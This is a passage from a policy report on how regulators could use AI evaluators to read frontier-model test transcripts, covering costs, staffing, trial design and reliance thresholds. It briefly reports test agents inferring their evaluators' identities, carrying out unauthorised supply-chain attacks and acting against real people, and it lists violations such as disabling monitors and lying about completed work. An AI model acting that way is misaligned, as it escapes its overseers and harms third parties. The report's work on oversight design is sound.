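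Caputo also recommends tracking how quickly officials approve findings and how often they reject them. A low rejection rate is suspicious only if the evaluator's error rate is higher. 30% of Heron's flags were false, so a reviewer who rejected 5 out of 100 would probably have approved about 25 false alarms. If only 5% of an evaluator's flags were false, the same reviewer might be doing excellent work.

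Managers may have to insist on these measures, because participants in Buçinca's experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI.

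## Steps for putting the system in place

No agency has yet combined all of these parts, and the order in which they are introduced matters. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could cancel state AI laws immediately but need years to develop the federal test methods and find the assessors to replace them. In the meantime, neither the state nor the federal system would work. It would be safer to keep existing rules in force until their replacement has passed a trial.

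| Step | Who acts | What it depends on | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal access to models and records | The legislature; until then, the agency by agreement | Votes, or developers' consent | The agency has obtained a full set of transcripts that the developer did not select |
| 2. Shared formats | The agency, developers and other national institutes | Consent, or a legal duty to file | The agency's software can recalculate a developer's reported scores from the transcripts |
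| 3. Secure computing and evaluator models | The agency's engineers and buyers | Money and readable records | Evaluators from two suppliers have read the same records on machines the agency controls |
| 4. Staff and pay | The agency's head; the legislature for money and pay limits | A budget | At least two people can do each essential job |
| 5. Parallel trial | Staff readers and a statistician | Records, computing and staff | The agency has published the results, including the evaluator's misses |
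| 6. Thresholds for relying on the evaluator | The agency's head, after public comment | The trial's results | Each type of decision has a published threshold |
| 7. Accredited auditors | The licensing body | A tested pass mark | At least two auditors have qualified in each area of risk |
| 8. Retesting | The agency, with notice of changes from suppliers and developers | A stored set of labelled cases | No new evaluator version reads live records before it passes |
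| 9. Fallback | The agency's head | A second evaluator and trained readers | Staff have worked for a week with the main evaluator switched off |

### Access and coverage

The EU's AI Office already has the legal power to demand access, but California mostly lacks it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

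Recommendations from November would have California set baseline standards, require independent verification throughout training and use, and give officials the power to order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on AI-driven research, including estimates of work completed without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

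Any new law should also require developers to keep their test transcripts for a fixed period, because regulators with a right of access still can't inspect records that have been deleted. An agency without legal powers can ask developers to agree to this in its testing agreements.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It says three early choices will shape how California manages AI risk for years: which companies the rules cover, how detailed safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort information about incidents. All three also affect what an AI evaluator can do.

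The regulator's workload depends on which developers the law covers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from August 2026, would keep the computing threshold in California's SB 53 but replace its $500 million revenue test with a test of $100 million in yearly spending on training. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet that the revenue test would miss.

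Each team does about 12 tests a year, so a legislature that raised the number of covered companies from five to ten would have to pay for seven teams instead of four, or accept less testing of each model.

### Frameworks, incident reports and formats

An AI evaluator can check a promise to run a named test every month and restrict the model if it fails more than 1% of the time, but not a promise to "monitor Heron closely". ARI's blueprint would require this kind of detail from developers, who would have to explain, for each risk, how they test for it, why that method is good enough, what result would make them act, and when they would notify the government.

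Detailed frameworks go out of date quickly. To address this, the regulator could require a test, a threshold and a response for every risk, but let developers replace a test by filing the new version and the reason for the change.

Incident reports are harder because officials first have to decide what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled which attacks companies must report. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, directed officials to consider expanding SB 53's definition of an incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kinds that large developers had recently disclosed.

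A broader definition of a reportable incident would bring in more near misses, and an AI evaluator could put the most urgent reports first. Staff should still read every report in the first year. A handful of companies probably won't send more than staff can manage, and the staff's judgements would provide the labelled cases needed to test the evaluator.

Filing formats need less political agreement. The Institute for Security and Technology lists what a filing rule should specify: the fields and their level of detail, how often and where developers file, and who settles disputes over redactions. It also wants the regulator to receive a confidential, unredacted copy. Agencies could start with the transcript format that UK AISI and CAISI already share, then ask each developer for one trial filing. If the agency's software can't reproduce the reported scores from the transcripts, either the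 format or the report needs fixing.

### Computing and evaluator models

An agency that only reads transcripts can use ordinary secure servers. An agency that holds a developer's weights needs much stronger security, because a foreign government might try to steal them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 top-end AI chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, far fewer than developers use for training. But the chips would have to be in a facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by other states. Under the plan, construction is expected to begin at least a year after the start, and the center would use national laboratories until then.

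The agency should therefore buy its reading capacity first and leave the model weights on the developer's servers. It still has to isolate its tests properly. In 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent in one of its test environments. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

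To avoid depending on one company, an agency needs evaluator models from at least two suppliers, preferably including one with open weights. AISI found that two recent open models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar for reading transcripts, which nobody has shown, the open model would be less capable than the latest closed models but still useful as a second reader and a backup.

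### Staff and pay

The Institute for Security and Technology expects that expert pay will limit CAISI more than computing power will. Special hiring rules can speed up recruitment but don't close the pay gap with industry. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", as FedScoop reported in July. Temporary staff would bring recent knowledge of how developers work, but they would leave with knowledge of the agency's evaluator.

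Turnover is already a problem at CAISI. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Other specialists in the field also change jobs. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one is now at Anthropic, one adviser is at OpenAI, and one is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports.

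Agencies should pair each temporary expert with a permanent employee and write down how the evaluator works. They also need rules that bar new recruits from decisions about their former employers.

### What it would cost

An American agency that oversees five developers might need about $17 million a year. The estimate assumes 40 tests a year with 20,000 transcripts each. The agency would have 24 technical staff, plus one support worker for every six technical staff. Four teams of four would run the tests, and three reviewers would read 800 transcripts per test between them, spending ten minutes on each transcript. The other five technical staff would be engineers, statisticians and auditor supervisors.

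IFP supplies the staff cost and the percentages. It multiplies a federal salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to include other employment costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. The estimate assumes that AI reading costs £3.30 per transcript, as in UK AISI's early scans, with the pound at $1.25. It also assumes that computing for each large investigation costs as much as it did for the Hugging Face breach investigation.

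| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 28 people at $350,000 | $9.8 million |
| Overhead | 10% of staff cost | $1.0 million |
| Outside specialists | 10% of staff and overhead | $1.1 million |
| Computing to run tests | 8% of staff and overhead | $0.9 million |
| AI reading | 800,000 transcripts at £3.30 | $3.3 million |
| Large investigations | Two at $400,000 | $0.8 million |
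| Total | | About $17 million |

The team sizes are guesses, and a real agency might also need more lawyers. The total excludes set-up costs. Based on the AI Office's tender, software to run tests on agents might cost around €1.5 million. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that setting up its whole proposed centre, including the secure facility, would cost $155 million to $275 million.

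Even so, the estimate is more than CAISI's regular $10 million and close to the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363, a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis. IFP's figure of $84 million is much higher because it covers far more work, including research on foreign AI and international standards.

AI reading alone costs almost four times as much as the computing in IFP's formula. The technical staff cost even more, at $8.4 million. But if transcripts became three times as long and AI prices didn't fall, the cost of AI reading would rise to about $10 million, more than the current cost of the staff.

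A shortage of money would also weaken the law. OpenAI has proposed mandatory CAISI tests before release, but developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to run the tests. With two teams instead of four, the agency could complete 24 of the 40 tests, and developers could release their models without the other 16.

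### The parallel trial

In a parallel trial, staff and the AI evaluator judge the same transcripts separately. The agency acts only on the staff's findings, so the evaluator's mistakes can't harm a developer or let a dangerous model through. The agency can also see how its decisions would have changed if it had relied on the evaluator.

No agency is known to have published such a trial for frontier models. ARI's blueprint proposes something similar for auditors. The government and a private verifier would both examine each developer for a time, and any marked difference between their results would prompt a review.

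A reasonable trial might use 2,000 transcripts, including 300 with planted violations. Two people would read each transcript without seeing the evaluator's answer or each other's, and a third would settle disagreements. The two readings would take 667 hours, or six to seven weeks for three full-time reviewers.

The trial can also give a better estimate of how many violations everyone missed. Suppose that among the other 1,700 transcripts, the evaluator finds 45 real violations and the people find 40, with 36 in common. The evaluator has caught 36 of the people's 40, or 90%. If it catches 90% of all violations, its 45 imply a total of 50:

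estimated total = evaluator's finds × people's finds / finds in common = 45 × 40 / 36 = 50

Together they found 49, so about one is missing. Biologists estimate wild animal populations this way, by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many are caught both times.

The formula assumes that people and the evaluator make unrelated mistakes, which the regulator can test with the planted cases. If the evaluator missed 30 of the 300 and the people missed 45, both should have missed the same four or five by chance. If both missed the same 15, they tend to miss the same kinds of cases, and the true total is probably higher than 50.

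At the end, officials should compare the decisions they made with those they would have made using the evaluator's findings alone. Agreement in all 20 decisions would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the evaluator's findings could still lead to a different decision about 14% of the time.

### Thresholds for relying on the evaluator

The agency should set its thresholds before it knows which evaluator will pass, and compare them with the low end of each result's confidence interval. To show a detection rate of at least 90%, for example, an evaluator would have to catch 281 of 300 planted violations, because catching 270 would leave the low end of the interval below 90%.

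Nobody has published standard figures, so these are only examples:

| Decision | Possible threshold |
|---|---|
| Ask a developer for an explanation | Staff confirm at least half of the evaluator's flags of that kind |
| Read only a sample of the unflagged transcripts in a routine test | The evaluator catches at least 281 of 300 planted violations of each kind |
| Count a clean result in favour of releasing a model | Each of two evaluators catches at least 293 of 300 of each kind, and staff find nothing serious in their own sample |
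| Find a breach or block a release | No threshold is enough: people must confirm the evidence |

The 293 corresponds to a detection rate of at least 95%. It's higher because a missed violation could put a dangerous model on the market, while a mistaken question takes up some of the developer's time.

Setting a separate threshold for each of ten kinds of violation would take 3,000 planted cases, so an agency might start with two or three kinds, such as disabling a monitor and lying about completed work. People would keep checking for the other kinds as before.

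ARI's blueprint includes a rule that revisions to safety standards may never reduce the public's safety margin. An agency could apply the same rule to its thresholds. Otherwise, officials under pressure to clear a backlog might lower a threshold because their evaluator had failed to meet it.

### Accrediting auditors

California has the earliest deadlines for licensing AI safety auditors. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September, provides for certifying independent verification organisations. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that developers don't have to use one, and that an audit would be relevant but not conclusive if someone later sued the developer. A second law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory registry for AI auditors from 2029.

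California's order requires officials to publish the application criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. It also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027, apparently for preparing the auditor registry.

May is probably too soon for the state to have a tested pass mark for auditors' AI tools. The first criteria could instead require applicants to name their evaluator models and report the models' error rates, and the state could add a pass mark after a trial. The auditors that companies have promised to hire by the end of December 2026 under the White House accord will start work before May.

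ARI would introduce private verifiers in three phases:

1. The government carries out every examination.
2. In each area of risk, the government and an accredited verifier chosen by the developer both examine the company.
3. Two accredited verifiers do most of the work. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

A risk area would move to the next phase only if the regulator certified that the area had enough qualified verifiers. The government would always decide for itself whether a developer's framework was good enough, and would keep doing some examinations in every area. This would preserve its skills and give it results to compare with the verifiers' work. The plan would cost more than handing all examinations to private verifiers, but the government could continue them if a private market never developed.

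### Retesting and failures

A supplier's update can change an evaluator overnight, so the agency's contract should require notice of updates and let the agency keep using the old version while it tests the new one. Running 300 planted violations and 5,000 harmless transcripts through a new version would cost about £17,500 at AISI's rate. This is cheap enough to do after every update if staff have already labelled the cases.

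A new target model needs a different check, because it may misbehave in ways the stored cases don't cover. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Staff should read a fresh sample of each new model's transcripts and add any unfamiliar violations to the test set. The regulator should also define which changes to an existing model require a new test, or developers could treat a major upgrade as routine maintenance.

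Agencies also have to plan for tests that go wrong. During one AISI test, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and it changed the security of its tests. It said some of the security work remained unfinished.

If the main evaluator fails, the agency should switch to a second one that has passed the same trial and recheck recent decisions that depended on the failed version. If both fail, the three reviewers in the cost estimate could read about 600 transcripts a week, or 4% of the total. The agency should decide in advance which tests to take those transcripts from.

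The law also has to specify what happens when such a failure makes the agency miss a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release the model. The extension should have a fixed limit so that developers don't have to wait indefinitely for the agency to repair its software.

### What countries and states can share

A small country could have five people sort incident reports, compare developers' claims with their filings, and test public models in the local language. The team would cost $1.75 million a year before overhead at IFP's American rate. The country would also have to make its own legal decisions. It would struggle to build a secure facility or persuade developers to provide unreleased models.

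National institutes already share some of this work. The UK and the US agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, share model access and exchange experts, and they have since jointly assessed Kimi K3. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and work on testing methods with its Australian counterpart. The UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety in June. AISI also publishes much of its testing software, so any country can use it without an agreement.

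Next, institutes could build a shared collection of planted violations. If ten institutes each contributed 300 cases of a different kind, they would have the 3,000 needed to set a separate threshold for each kind. IFP similarly recommends that national institutes develop technical capacity for AI verification together. Each institute should also keep some cases private, in case a developer obtains the shared collection or all the institutes choose an evaluator with the same blind spot.

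Sharing evidence for enforcement is harder, because a country that wants to fine a developer may need original transcripts that the developer gave to another government in confidence. Agreements should settle in advance who can receive such records and use them in a legal case.

American states can share filings more easily. California may accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard. A developer that chooses this route but breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). States could adopt the same arrangement for one another's reports and jointly pay for an evaluator to read them.

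### What can start within six months

CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office could begin a parallel trial without new laws, using records they already have or can obtain. They might spend two months agreeing on a format and choosing evaluators, two months preparing labelled cases, and two months running the trial. By mid-2027 they could publish error rates and the first thresholds for sorting reports and reading routine tests. Hiring may take longer than this schedule allows, so they would probably have to borrow staff from other work for the first trial.

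Compulsory access in the US, a duty to keep transcripts, and the power to delay a release all need legislation. In California, an ordinary bill usually takes effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. Moses notes that the state could act sooner through an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or through the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force.

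METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the trend it found in 2025. At that pace, task length would triple during a six-month trial and grow 32-fold in 18 months. A law that named a particular evaluator or test would probably be out of date before it took effect. Lawmakers should instead pass a law that sets duties to keep records and provide access, and lets the agency update the tests and thresholds.
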